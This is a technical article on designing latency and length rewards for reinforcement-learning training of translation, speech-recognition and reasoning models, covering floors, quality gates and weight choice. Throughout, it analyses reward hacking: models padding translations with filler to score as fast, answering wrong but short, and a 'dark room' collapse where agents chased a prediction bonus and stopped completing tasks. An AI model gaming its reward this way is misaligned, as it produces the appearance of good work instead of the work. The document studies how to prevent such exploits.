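With the floor, AL fell quickly at first and then rose slowly, while COMET rose and levelled off. According to Xu and colleagues, the model lowers AL first because that is easy. After that, it can increase the reward only by translating better.

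They also trained a version without normalisation, which had lower quality at the same latency. The cause is less clear, because they don't state whether the reward used COMET on a scale of 0 to 1 or 0 to 100. Without normalisation, that choice changes the relative influence of lag a hundredfold.

### Where the floor applies

The preprint of SeqPO-SiMT prints the floored latency score as

L = max(m, (AL − group mean) / group standard deviation)

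where m is the number of source words in a chunk. Taken literally, this formula removes latency from the reward.

This happens because a normalised score can't be very large in a small group. In a group of five, it is largest when one rollout is slow and the other four are equally fast. If the slow rollout is g words behind the others, the mean lag is 0.2g above theirs, and the slow rollout's lag is 0.8g above the mean. The standard deviation is 0.4g, so the normalised lag is exactly 2, whatever the size of g. The chunks in the paper's examples have three words, so m = 3. L is the larger of m and the normalised lag, so it is 3 for every rollout. The reward becomes 2q − 3, and the rollouts' rewards differ only because of quality. This is also true for any other chunk of two or more words, because m is then at least as large as the normalised lag.

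The results suggest that the training code did not follow the literal formula. Under that formula, SeqPO-SiMT would have had the same objective as a version that Xu and colleagues trained on COMET alone, but the COMET-only version had higher latency at the same quality. The rapid early fall in AL also suggests that latency affected the reward. The comparison with and without the floor can't confirm this, because removing latency from the reward would also have prevented the collapse.

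A likelier reading is that the floor applies to AL itself, before normalisation:

L = (max(m, AL) − group mean) / group standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the floored lags. The units then match, since m and AL are both in words, while a normalised score has no unit. The value is also sensible. A system that receives three words at a time and immediately writes three words of translation has an AL of about 2, so a floor of 3 gives no extra credit for staying less than one chunk behind. This reading is an inference from the formula and the results, not a finding about the code.

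The next table applies both readings to five invented translations with m = 3. Rollout D is a decent translation padded with filler.

| Rollout | COMET | AL | Reward without a floor | Reward with the floor as printed | Reward with the floor on AL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86 | 6 | 2.28 | 0 | 1.43 |
| B | 84 | 4 | 0.64 | −2 | 1.39 |
| C | 83 | 4 | −0.36 | −3 | 0.39 |
| D (filler) | 82 | −9 | 0.98 | −4 | 0.37 |
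| E | 80 | 5 | −3.54 | −6 | −3.59 |

Without a floor, the padded translation ranks second, ahead of two better ones. With the floor on AL, its lag counts as 3 instead of −9, and it drops to fourth. The floor also makes differences in lag between the other translations count for more. Without it, the filler raises the standard deviation to 5.5 words, so the two-word difference between A and B is only 0.36 standard deviations. With the floor, the standard deviation is about one word, and the same difference is 1.96 standard deviations.

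Even with the floor, filler can earn the same latency score as a prompt translation. Rollout D gets the same latency score as a translation without filler that lags by three words, and it stays close behind C. The floor does remove the incentive to add more filler once AL is below 3.

Ouyang and colleagues tried the floor on their speech-translation model and describe it as a limit on normalised latency, as in the printed formula. Training was unstable with the floor at the chunk size, which was 1.12 seconds, but they could complete it with the floor at a third of that. If they applied the floor to normalised latency and measured the chunk in seconds, a floor of 1.12 would leave latency differences only among about the slowest two of the 16 rollouts in a typical group. A floor of 0.37 would leave them among the slowest five or six. They don't state the unit, so this is only one possible explanation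 for the instability, but it fits their finding that the floored version ended up slower than one with normalisation alone.

### Speed is easier to learn than quality

Ouyang and colleagues also consider the latency score easier to improve than the quality score, since the model only has to write earlier, whether or not the translation is right. Writing earlier is much the same change for every sentence, while better wording requires different changes, such as translating "bark" as a tree's rather than a dog's in one sentence and choosing the right verb in another.

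This matters because all sentences share the model's parameters. Suppose the latency and quality gradients are equally large for each sentence, but the latency gradients all point the same way while the quality gradients point in unrelated directions. Averaged over a batch of 32, the size Xu and colleagues used, the latency gradient keeps its full size, while the quality gradient shrinks to about 1/√32, or 18%, of its size. The difference is smaller in real updates, because some improvements in quality also carry over between sentences, but normalising the scores doesn't reduce it.

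In the collapse without the floor, COMET fell, probably because the habit of writing more and earlier spread across sentences faster than improvements in wording did. The fall is hard to explain otherwise. With the reward 2q − L and no floor, the covariance between normalised quality and the reward is 2 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between quality and lag within a group. This covariance is always at least 1, so better translations earned higher rewards on average in every group where quality varied. If each sentence had its own parameters, COMET should therefore have risen.

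### The fastest outputs are often useless

Many latency measures give their best scores to outputs that hardly depend on the input. For example, filler gets a negative AL, and a reasoning model answers fastest by guessing immediately.

Normalisation partly solves this problem. Suppose one of five translations is nonsense and the other four are good. Its normalised quality is close to −2, which the weight on quality doubles to −4. Its latency can add at most 2, so its reward is at most about −2 and training makes it less probable.

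Gradual padding is harder to stop because each step lowers quality only slightly. The padded rollout D in the table is only one COMET point below the group average, and without a floor its speed more than offsets that. As training makes padding more common, all five translations may contain some, leaving no clean translation for comparison. The reward can then again favor the one with slightly more filler. A floor on AL stops this once every rollout's lag is below m, because the latency scores are then equal.

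### When only speed differs

When all the rollouts in a group have the same quality, latency alone determines their advantages, just as length does under an additive length penalty on very hard questions. How much the latency weight then matters depends on how the advantages are calculated.

Suppose four answers to a maths problem are all wrong and have 100, 3,000, 5,000 and 7,900 tokens. The table gives the advantage of the shortest, a bare guess, for two latency weights and three ways of computing the advantage. The weight multiplies the length in thousands of tokens in the first two rows and the normalised length in the third.

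| Calculation | Latency weight 0.1 | Latency weight 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Add the scores, subtract the group mean, divide by the standard deviation | +1.37 | +1.37 |
| Add the scores and subtract the group mean only | +0.39 | +0.004 |
| Normalise each score separately, then add | +0.14 | +0.001 |

In the first row, which is ordinary GRPO, the weight cancels. The small constant that implementations add to the divisor makes little difference unless the weight is tiny. With a constant of one millionth, the weight would have to fall to about 0.00000035 to halve the guess's advantage. In the third row, the weight doesn't cancel. Latency has a weight of 1 in the SeqPO-SiMT reward, so the guess would get the full +1.37.

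A single correct answer changes the outcome. If the longest answer is right and earns 1 point, ordinary GRPO with a latency weight of 0.001 gives it an advantage of +1.73 and the guess −0.57. A designer who tests a small weight only on groups with mixed results could therefore conclude that it is harmless, although with that same weight, latency alone determines the advantages whenever every answer is wrong.

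Groups in which every rollout fails are common. Early in the training run for NVIDIA's *DLER*, a method for shortening reasoning, all 16 rollouts scored zero on about half of the prompts, counting answers that scored zero for exceeding the length limit. If each rollout succeeds with probability p, all G of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. At a 5% success rate, this is 44% for groups of 16 and 77% for groups of five.

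A floor changes little for the wrong answers in the example. With a floor of 1,000 tokens, the guess still counts as the shortest, and its advantage falls only from 1.37 to 1.26. When all the answers are right, the designer usually wants the reward to favor the shorter ones.

### A small bonus that ended in collapse

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested how much damage a small extra reward can do in failing groups. The extra reward was for prediction, but the same arithmetic applies to a reward for speed. Wang trained language models on ALFWorld, a set of text-based simulated household tasks with up to 50 steps each. Success earned 10 points and failure 0. At each step, the model also predicted what it would observe next and earned 0.1 times the change in its prediction accuracy since the previous step.

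Over a whole task the changes largely cancel, so the bonus adds up to at most 0.1, or 1% of the reward for success. Yet all eleven runs that kept this bonus under ordinary GRPO collapsed. On ALFWorld, the models ended up predicting almost perfectly but completing no tasks. The title refers to a philosophical puzzle in which an agent that wants to avoid surprises ought to sit in a dark room where nothing happens.

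Wang traces the collapse to groups in which every attempt failed. Rewards in those groups differed mainly because of the bonus, along with a small penalty for invalid actions, and dividing by the standard deviation magnified these differences. The model moved towards predictable situations and failed more often, which produced more such groups. Bonus coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 led to advantages of similar size, peaking between about 7 and 9, and all three runs ended at a success rate of 1% or less.

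Advantages that large are impossible in a group of four complete attempts, where the limit is 1.5 under the definition of standard deviation that Wang uses. The software normalised every step of every attempt together, up to 200 values at a time, which raises the limit to about 14. Normalising this way also meant that accuracy changes still counted fully at each step, even if they cancelled out over the task.

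The table gives success rates near the end of training for a model with four billion parameters.

| Training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO, no bonus | 49.5% |
| Ordinary GRPO with the bonus | 1.0% |
| Bonus, subtracting the mean without dividing | 51.6% |
| No bonus, subtracting the mean without dividing | 52.6% |
| Bonus, leaving out groups where every attempt failed | 39.6% |
| Bonus normalised separately, with its contribution capped | 31.2% |
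| Random bonus with the same variance | 23.4% |

Removing the division prevented the collapse completely, and the bonus then made almost no difference. Leaving out the failed groups helped less, perhaps because it discarded between 23% and 77% of the data at each step. Separate normalisation also prevented the collapse but left the model well below the version without a bonus. Most of these figures come from a single run, with a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the difference between 51.6% and 52.6% could be noise, but the fall from about 50% to 1% is far larger than that error.

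The random bonus lowered success but never caused a full collapse. The model couldn't influence the bonus, so training had no behaviour to reinforce. From comparisons like this, Wang concludes that an extra reward is most dangerous when it keeps varying within groups and the model can raise it without doing the task. A latency reward usually meets both conditions. A floor limits the variation, because the latency score stops varying once every rollout in a group is below the floor.

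The bonus can also do harm without exact ties in the task score. On WebShop, a simulated online shop that scores each purchase between 0 and 1, the bonus held the model back from the start when the catalogue was small. With the full catalogue, training kept pace with the version without a bonus for about 60 steps and then collapsed. WebShop is closer to translation, where COMET scores are seldom identical but often nearly so.

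Once a model had collapsed, Wang could not restore its success rate by training for 120 more steps, reducing the bonus to zero, or removing the division. Reducing the bonus to zero early enough did work, and the final success rate was 40.1%. If latency takes over a training run in the same way, going back to an earlier checkpoint is probably safer than lowering the latency weight and continuing.

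### A latency term that is too weak

A latency term can also have too little influence. Waiting gives a translation model more context, so a reward for quality tends to make the model slower, and the lag falls only if the latency term outweighs this tendency.

For separately normalised scores, the break-even point is easy to find. Let the reward be q − λl, where λ is the weight on latency and ρ is again the correlation between quality and lag within the group. The covariance between lag and reward is

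ρ − λ

If the correlation ρ is greater than λ, slower rollouts earn more on average, and training tends to increase latency even though the reward penalises it. At λ = 0.5, this happens when ρ is above 0.5. The SeqPO-SiMT reward has the same break-even point when the floor isn't active, because a weight of 2 on quality is equivalent to a weight of 0.5 on latency.

Ouyang and colleagues tested several latency weights and averaged five training runs for each. Lowering the weight from 0.5 to 0.2 made the model slower, as expected from the formula for groups with a correlation above 0.2. Raising it made the model faster but its translations worse. Even at 0.5, the model was slower with every reward design they compared than it had been after supervised training, when its lag was about 1.2 seconds.

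## Paying for speed only when quality is good enough

A latency floor limits the reward for speed, and a smaller latency weight reduces it, but a bad translation still gets credit for being fast. A quality gate removes that credit by giving the worst latency score to any output below a quality threshold the designer sets, however early the output appeared.

### A gate on each sentence

Ouyang and colleagues built their speech-translation reward around such a gate. They call the method Hierarchical Policy Optimization (HPO), because latency counts only once quality is acceptable. A rollout translates up to 67 seconds of speech, so it usually contains several sentences. Each sentence gets a MetricX quality score q, from −25 to 0, and a latency l:

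l = LAAL, if q is −5 or higher

l = 10 seconds, if q is below −5

They chose ten seconds because most translations arrive sooner than that. The quality and latency scores are then averaged over the sentences of the rollout, and the reward is

r = z of average quality − 0.5 × z of average latency

where z again means normalised within the group. The table applies the gate to two invented rollouts of the same recording. It also includes a gate on the whole rollout, which compares the average quality with the threshold.

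| | Rollout A | Rollout B |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX of the four sentences | −2, −3, −3, −4 | −1, −1, −2, −12 |
| Lag of the four sentences, in seconds | 1.6, 1.5, 1.7, 1.6 | 1.0, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 |
| Average latency without a gate | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Average latency, gate on the whole rollout | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Average latency, gate on each sentence | 1.6 | 3.3 |

Rollout B is faster than A but gets one sentence badly wrong. Its average quality is −4, which passes a gate applied to the whole rollout, so B gets full credit for speed, even on the bad sentence. Applying the gate to each sentence scores B as twice as slow as A because of that one sentence.

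Under this rule, a single failed sentence greatly worsens the latency score. In a recording of ten sentences with a typical lag of 1.4 seconds, it adds 0.86 seconds to the average, and the model would have to translate each of the other nine almost a second earlier to offset it. When the rollouts in a group differ in how many sentences fail, the latency score therefore mostly reflects the number of failures and acts as a second quality score. Actual lag matters mainly between rollouts with the same number of failures.

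Ouyang and colleagues write that they normalise quality and latency separately, but their printed formula divides the latency difference by the standard deviation of quality. The effective latency weight would then depend on how much the translations differ in quality. If the standard deviation is one second for latency and half a MetricX point for quality, the weight of 0.5 would act like a weight of 1. If the standard deviation of quality is instead a tenth of a point, it would act like a weight of 5, so latency would dominate whenever the translations were about equally good. The printed denominator is probably a mistake, but anyone reusing the method should check this line in the released code.

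### What the gate changed

Ouyang and colleagues started from InfiniSST, a supervised model that translates speech in chunks of about a second. Their version was built on a language model with four billion parameters. They had 1,592 hours of training speech for English-to-Chinese translation. A run of 500 steps took about 20 hours on 24 processors, eight of which only computed rewards.

They compared four ways of combining the same two scores. Latency is in milliseconds, and higher is better for the other three columns.

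| Training | Latency | COMET | MetricX | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 1,216 | 0.735 | −4.52 | 44.5 |
| Normalisation only | 1,555 | 0.798 | −3.41 | 41.1 |
| Normalisation with a latency floor | 1,805 | 0.806 | −3.39 | 42.2 |
| Gate on the whole rollout | 1,544 | 0.816 | −3.27 | 42.8 |
| Gate on each sentence | 1,383 | 0.823 | −3.21 | 43.4 |

Of the four trained designs, the sentence gate had the best result in every column. Training with it added 167 milliseconds of delay to the supervised model, compared with 339 for normalisation alone. Gating the whole rollout improved quality over normalisation alone but hardly changed latency, which fits the example of rollout B, where good sentences mask one bad one.

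Surprisingly, a rule for withholding speed credit produced a faster model. This may be partly because of how the test measures latency. In testing, as in training, a sentence that the alignment tool can't pair counts as ten seconds late and gets the worst quality score, −25. Pairing one more sentence in every hundred therefore lowers average latency by about 86 milliseconds and raises MetricX by about 0.22, even if the timing of the other sentences stays the same. MetricX was 0.20 higher with the sentence gate than with normalisation alone, so fewer unpaired sentences could account for about 80 of the 172 milliseconds saved. They could account for more only if the paired translations got worse.

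How the team chose the final model may also have affected the latencies. From each run they kept the checkpoint with the highest quality score on validation data, whatever its latency. Waiting tends to improve quality, so this favours slower checkpoints. The table has one figure per design and no measure of spread, so small differences, such as the 11 milliseconds between normalisation alone and the gate on the whole rollout, may be noise.

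### Moving the threshold and the maximum

Ouyang and colleagues also varied the threshold and the maximum latency, averaging five training runs for each setting. Raising the threshold from −5 to −3 made the model much slower. They suggest that the model had trouble reaching the required quality and so did less to reduce latency. The averages in the table support this. The supervised model started at −4.52 on the test talks, already above −5, but even the finished model averaged only −3.21, still below −3. Lowering the threshold to −7 or −9 made the model faster but its translations worse, because more of the poor translations earned credit for speed.

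The threshold therefore has to be close to the quality the starting model already reaches on a typical input. If it is much higher, most sentences fail in every rollout and speed earns no reward. A much lower threshold lets nearly every sentence pass, so the reward becomes the ordinary weighted sum.

Reducing the maximum latency from ten seconds to five lowered translation quality. A lower maximum reduces the penalty for a failed translation, which is scored as if it had lagged by the maximum. With a maximum of five seconds, a good translation that lags by six would score worse than a failed one. The maximum should be at least as long as the longest delay the designer would accept for a good output.

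Doubling the maximum to 20 seconds changed little, which is what we would expect if the code divides by the standard deviation of latency. When failures account for most of the variation in a group, doubling the latency assigned to them roughly doubles the standard deviation too, so the normalised scores stay about the same. If the code divided by the standard deviation of quality, as the printed formula does, doubling the maximum would nearly double the latency term in those groups. The result is indirect evidence that the printed denominator is a mistake.

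### When a gate cancels the penalty

A gate can be written in two correct ways. Let g be 1 for an output that passes and 0 for one that fails, and let d be a delay score that runs from 0 for the fastest output to 1 for the slowest. The designer can add a bonus for speed and withhold it from failing outputs:

r = q + λ × g × (1 − d)

Or the designer can subtract a penalty for delay and charge failing outputs the full amount:

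r = q − λ × (g × d + 1 − g)

The two rewards differ by the constant λ, which disappears when GRPO subtracts the group mean. Multiplying the penalty by the gate gives a different result:

r = q − λ × g × d

Here a failing output pays no penalty, so it gets the same latency score as the fastest output in the group.

The streaming recognition reward has this third form. Zheng, who took the idea of a gate from HPO, describes it as withholding latency credit from rollouts that match too few of the spoken words. But the printed reward is

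r = (1 − WER) − λ × g × d

with the delay score scaled so that the fastest rollout in the group gets 0 and the slowest gets 1. The next table compares two invented rollouts of a 20-word utterance. Zheng doesn't state the threshold, so the example assumes that a rollout must match 80% of the words.

| | Rollout A | Rollout B |
|---|---|---|
| Words matched | 16 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Errors | 4 wrong words, 1 extra word | 5 missing words |
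| 1 − WER | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Gate | passes | fails |
| Delay score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reward as printed, λ = 0.01 | 0.745 | 0.750 |
| Reward with the full penalty for failing, λ = 0.01 | 0.745 | 0.740 |

As printed, the reward ranks the failing rollout first. Charging it the full penalty reverses the order.

With λ = 0.01, the weight on latency in Zheng's final model, this happens only when the two error rates are almost equal. One more correct word in a 20-word utterance raises the reward by 0.05, five times the full range of the delay penalty. Even in a 30-second utterance, the longest in the training data, one more correct word raises the reward by about 0.01 at a normal speaking rate. But when the error rates are equal, GRPO divides by a very small standard deviation, so the 0.005 difference in reward between A and B can become a full-sized advantage. The mistake therefore does the most harm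 in groups where rollouts with equal error rates fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Such groups may be rare for a recogniser that gets over 90% of words right.

Zheng updated only the language-model part of the recogniser, leaving the audio encoder unchanged, and trained at a single delay setting of 480 milliseconds. The table compares results on eight English test sets for the supervised model and the model after reinforcement learning. The last column gives the delay that one utterance in twenty exceeded.

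| Delay setting | Word error rate | Median delay, in seconds | Delay exceeded by 5%, in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 ms | 10.91% → 8.76% | 0.75 → 0.74 | 0.95 → 0.95 |
| 240 ms | 9.14% → 8.18% | 0.91 → 0.86 | 1.11 → 1.07 |
| 480 ms | 8.24% → 7.84% | 1.15 → 1.04 | 1.35 → 1.26 |
| 960 ms | 7.75% → 7.66% | 1.63 → 1.53 | 1.85 → 1.76 |

The model also improved at settings it didn't see during this stage, mostly by making fewer errors at the tightest setting and mostly by reducing delay at the loosest.

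Zheng also tried latency weights of 0.025, 0.05 and 0.075, which all gave almost the same balance between errors and delay. A likely reason is that a good recogniser often produces the same transcript in every rollout of an utterance, so only delay differs and the weight cancels. A weight of 0.01 gave fewer errors at the longer delay settings and slightly worse results at 80 milliseconds.

These results don't show what the gate contributed, because Zheng reports no run without it. Zheng also reports no run with a latency weight of zero, so some of the accuracy gain could come from reinforcement learning on WER alone. The code may use one of the correct forms, since the text describes the intended behaviour correctly.

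### Requiring a correct answer

In mathematics, the natural threshold is a correct answer. Liu and colleagues tested this threshold as a gate in their work on GDPO, which normalises each reward separately. They trained three reasoning models on 40,000 competition problems for 500 steps, with 16 rollouts per problem. A correct answer earned one point, and a response of at most 4,000 tokens earned another.

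Without a gate, training improved the length reward first. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO, while its accuracy on the training problems dropped. Accuracy then recovered and kept improving with GDPO, but with GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps, and the longest responses grew longer.

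The obvious remedy is to reduce the weight on length. The next table shows results on AIME 2024 for a seven-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO. Each cell gives the accuracy, then the share of responses over the 4,000-token limit. Before this training, the model scored 55.4% and exceeded the limit in 85.6% of its responses.

| Weight on length | Length reward for any answer | Length reward for correct answers only |
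|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 53.1% / 0.2% | 57.7% / 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 54.4% / 1.5% | 56.0% / 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 53.8% / 0.8% | 57.7% / 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 54.7% / 3.9% | 57.7% / 32.8% |

Without the gate, lowering the length reward's weight to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed the result, and accuracy stayed below that of the untrained model at every weight. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model tends to maximise the easier reward first unless the weights differ enough to make up for the difference in difficulty. The weight also matters little in the end because a model can learn to stop before 4,000 tokens on almost every problem. All the rollouts in a group then earn the same length reward, so their ranking is the same whether its weight is 1 or 0.5.

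The gate changes the ranking itself. If both rewards have a weight of 1, the totals are as follows.

| Response | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct but too long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong but short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and too long | 0 | 0 |

With the gate, giving up on a problem early no longer earns any reward. Training accuracy fell only slightly at the start and then recovered. At equal weights, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while over-length responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. AIME has only 30 problems, so the 4.6-point gain is less than two problems, although each figure averages 16 attempts. Across five mathematics tests, average accuracy rose from 68.8% to 70.4%, compared with 68.0% for the untrained model, and over-length responses rose from 0.2% to 4.9%.

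Liu and colleagues also report that changing the weight has more predictable effects once the gate is in place. This is true of their GRPO runs, where the share of over-length responses on AIME rose steadily from 29.2% to 51.2% as the weight fell from 1 to 0.25. But in the GDPO runs in the table, nearly all the change in that share came between weights of 1 and 0.75, and accuracy didn't rise or fall consistently with the weight.

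With separate normalisation, the gated length reward also overlaps with the correctness reward. If every correct response in a group is short, the two rewards are identical, and GDPO in effect counts correctness twice. HPO has the same overlap, since a failed sentence lowers the quality score and raises the latency score. Some of a gate's effect might therefore come from a larger weight on quality. The ungated runs suggest that this weighting doesn't explain the whole effect in mathematics, since even with a quarter of the weight on length, AIME accuracy was three points below the gated result.

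For programming, Liu and colleagues scored quality as the share of tests that a program passes, but gave the length reward only if it passed them all. A program that passes 19 of 20 tests therefore gets no length reward. On a set of contest problems, the seven-billion-parameter model's average pass rate rose from 47.3% to 65.8% with GDPO, and over-length responses fell from 83.0% to 14.3%. They trained no programming model without this requirement, so these figures show only that such a strict requirement is workable.

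### Penalising the length of correct answers only

The length reward in those experiments has just two values, so a response of 3,900 tokens earns as much as one of 900. Many designs instead give more credit for every token saved. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, a study from June 2026, examined whether restricting this kind of reward to correct answers keeps training stable. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics problems for 1,200 steps, with 16 rollouts per problem and ordinary GRPO. Leaving out a small reward for correct formatting, their general formula is

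r = c + α × c × (1 − ℓ/L) − β × (1 − c) × (1 − ℓ/L)

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens and L is the limit of 8,192. The weight α, set to 0.3, controls the bonus for short correct answers. The weight β controls how much length counts for wrong ones, so β = 0 is a gate.

The table shows results on MATH-500, where the model scored 88.8% with 5,553 tokens per answer before training. Lee and colleagues call a run collapsed when answers average fewer than about 500 reasoning tokens and accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for at least 200 steps.

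| Weight on wrong answers (β) | Accuracy at step 400 | Collapse begins at step | Accuracy at step 1,200 | Tokens at step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, first run | 88.6% | none | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| 0, second run | 87.8% | 600 | 59.6% | 591 |
| 0.01 | 87.8% | 600 | 65.8% | 901 |
| 0.05 | 88.0% | 800 | 61.8% | 991 |
| 0.10 | 86.8% | 1,000 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

Every run with a length term on wrong answers collapsed, even when the term's weight was only 0.01, and so did one of the two runs with the gate. The other gated run lost little accuracy on MATH-500 but fell from 55.3% to 33.2% on OlympiadBench, which has harder problems. All five runs still looked healthy at step 400, so the problem would not have shown up in a shorter experiment.

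Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse of the ungated runs largely to groups in which every answer is wrong, where β cancels out no matter how small it is. They say the advantages grow without limit as the answers' lengths become similar, but no advantage in a group of 16 can exceed 3.9.

A gate removes length pressure from groups where every answer is wrong, but not from groups where every answer is right. If the model solves a problem 95% of the time, about 44% of its groups of 16 answers are entirely correct, and in those groups the shortest answer always gets the highest advantage. Lee and colleagues explain the second run by saying that the correct answers became too compressed and the division then magnified the small differences between them. The gate acts only after an answer has become too short to be right, and by then the model may have also learned to answer briefly on problems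 that need more reasoning.

There is some reason to doubt the paper's explanation of the ungated runs. It assumes a penalty that grows with length, but the β term in the printed formula penalises short wrong answers more than long ones. With β = 0.1, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens loses 0.088 and one of 8,000 loses 0.002. Collapse also began later as β increased, which would fit the printed formula if the bonus for short correct answers caused the collapse and the β term counteracted it. These are single runs, so the order could easily be chance.

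Two published methods in the comparison raise a similar doubt, because both collapsed without favouring short wrong answers. GRPO-LEAD gives every wrong answer −1, whatever its length, and ReCut, as printed, penalises short wrong answers more than long ones. The clearest case for the original explanation is a plain penalty of 0.3 × ℓ/L on all answers, which does favour short wrong ones and left the model at 68.0% accuracy and 561 tokens. Overall, the experiments give stronger support to a broader warning that rewarding every token saved can end in collapse, even when only correct answers qualify.

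Lee and colleagues found three kinds of reward stable. One rewards accuracy alone, which still reduced answers from 5,553 tokens to 4,091 without lowering accuracy. Another uses a fixed length limit, as Liu and colleagues did. Once all the answers are under the limit, nothing is gained by shortening them further, which is also how a latency floor works. Their own method, Adaptive Correct-Only Efficiency Reward (ACOER), keeps a bonus for every token saved but adjusts it in two ways during training:

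- It measures length against a budget, set at 85% of the recent average length of correct answers and never below 512 tokens. With a fixed limit, the bonus would keep growing as answers became shorter.
- It starts with a bonus weight of 0.02 and raises it by 2% at a time. If accuracy has fallen by more than two points over the last 100 steps, it lowers the weight by 5% instead.

After training with ACOER, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 88.4%, and its answers averaged 2,134 tokens, a reduction of 62%. The reduction was largest on the easiest of five difficulty levels, where the model used 79% fewer tokens with no change in accuracy. On the hardest level, it used 53% fewer tokens, and accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%.

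The logarithm in the ACOER bonus is undefined for answers longer than 1.2 times the budget. Since the budget is 85% of the average length, this affects every answer more than 2% longer than average, so the code must handle these answers in a way the formula omits. Lee and colleagues also tested only one small model with few random seeds. The two runs with β = 0 show that a method that avoids collapse in one run may not avoid it every time.

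### What a gate costs

A gate creates a jump in the reward at the threshold. Suppose two HPO rollouts of a ten-sentence recording are identical except for one sentence, which MetricX scores at −4.9 in the first and −5.1 in the second. Their average quality differs by 0.02 points on a 25-point scale, but their average latency differs by 0.86 seconds. A 0.2-point difference on one sentence is too small to mean much, so the larger part of the reward may depend on noise in the metric.

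A gradual threshold would reduce this effect. For example, the reward could use the real lag for a sentence scoring −3 or better, ten seconds for one scoring −7 or worse, and a proportional mixture of the two for scores in between. The same difference of 0.2 points would then change the average latency by about 0.04 seconds. The drawback is that a mediocre output would get some credit for speed that it wouldn't get with a sharp threshold.

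Gates also remove the pressure for speed on hard inputs. If all 16 translations of a sentence fail, each counts as ten seconds late, and translating it sooner earns no extra reward. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the gate raised the share of over-length responses by about 12 percentage points on AIME, but by only 1.3 on the easier MATH set. Users have to wait for wrong answers too, so the designer can limit the wait with a maximum output length, such as the 8,000 tokens that Liu and colleagues allowed during training. A live system needs a similar limit on delay, because the listener can't wait indefinitely for a difficult sentence.

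A gate's reliability depends on the accuracy of its scorer. HPO uses MetricX both to score quality and to decide which sentences pass the gate, so an error in MetricX can count twice. For example, MetricX scored the reply "Yes, I understand" close to perfect, so the reply would have passed the gate easily and earned credit for a very short delay. The alignment tool keeps most such replies out of the reward.

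The same threshold may also represent different levels of quality in different languages. When Ouyang and colleagues filtered their training data with a related version of MetricX, they required a score of at least −4 for Chinese and German but accepted −5 for Japanese. For the reward, they give a single threshold of −5. If the metric scores Japanese translations lower than Chinese or German ones of the same quality, more of them will miss the threshold, and the Japanese model will be rewarded less often for speed.

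Adding a separate check to the gate would make the design less dependent on one metric. The alignment tool already checks whole sentences, but it can't detect a missing clause, such as "as they are grayed out", in an otherwise well-translated sentence. The gate could catch this by also requiring every clause of the source to appear in the translation, but it would need a scorer that detects omissions more reliably than MetricX does.

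## Setting the weight and testing the trained model

Floors and gates determine which outputs earn credit for speed, and the weight λ determines how much that credit counts. The value of λ is hard to interpret once the scores have been normalised.

### An exchange rate in standard deviations

Before normalisation, λ can be stated in points of quality per word or per second of delay. After it, λ is an exchange rate between standard deviations. The SeqPO-SiMT reward, leaving out the floor, is

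r = 2 × z of COMET − z of AL

Suppose the translations of a sentence have a standard deviation of 1 point in COMET (on the 0–100 scale) and 2 words in lag. A translation that runs 2 words later loses 1 unit of reward, while one that is a point better gains 2 units. Two words of lag are therefore worth half a COMET point, or a quarter of a point per word. In general, when λ multiplies quality,

value of one word = σ_q / (λ × σ_l)

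where σ_q and σ_l are again the group's standard deviations. When λ multiplies latency instead, the value is λ × σ_q / σ_l.

This rate changes during training even if λ stays the same. Training tends to make the rollouts for a sentence more alike, and the two spreads may not shrink at the same pace. In the table, the weight on quality stays at 2 while the spreads vary.

| Invented stage of training | COMET spread | Lag spread | Value of one word |
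|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 point | 2 words | 0.25 points |
| Timing has settled, wording still varies | 1 point | 0.5 words | 1 point |
| Both have settled | 0.25 points | 0.5 words | 0.25 points |
| Wording has settled, timing still varies | 0.25 points | 2 words | 0.06 points |

The second row is a plausible early stage of training, because speed is easier to learn than wording. At that stage, saving one word would offset the loss of a full COMET point in the reward, four times as much as at the start. A designer can detect this drift by recording both spreads during training and using them to compute how many COMET points a word is worth. Dividing by the starting spreads throughout training would prevent it.

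The formula can also be solved for λ. With the spreads in the first row, a designer who would give up half a COMET point to save one word needs a quality weight of λ = 1 / (0.5 × 2) = 1.

### How three teams chose λ

Xu and colleagues chose the weight by scoring 50 samples with a range of values and checking the scores by hand, which avoided training a model for each value. They picked a weight of 2 on quality as a good balance.

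Such judgments can put limits on λ. Suppose the spreads are again 1 point and 2 words, and a reader prefers a translation that is 1 point better but 3 words slower. The reward ranks that translation higher only if λ is above 1.5. If the same reader rejects an improvement of half a point for the same delay, λ must be below 3. Judging a few dozen pairs like these would take an afternoon and narrow the range. But the samples come from a model that hasn't learned any exploits yet, so this method can't show whether a weight will encourage filler later.

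Ouyang and colleagues swept latency weights around 0.5 and measured the results of training at each value, but this took far more computation. With five runs of 500 steps, each value of λ takes roughly 2,400 processor-hours.

Zheng chose the lowest of four latency weights, 0.01, for the streaming recogniser. Zheng tested training lengths of up to 3,000 steps at a weight of 0.025, but trained the final model for 5,000 steps at 0.01. If the runs with higher weights were shorter, part of the advantage of 0.01 may come from the extra training. Zheng also compared the weights on the same eight test sets used for the main results, which can make the chosen weight look slightly better than it would on new recordings.

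### Why the weights can't be compared

The three weights apply to different quantities.

| Work | Weight | Quality score | Latency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 2 on quality | COMET, normalised in groups of 5 | AL in words, normalised, with a floor |
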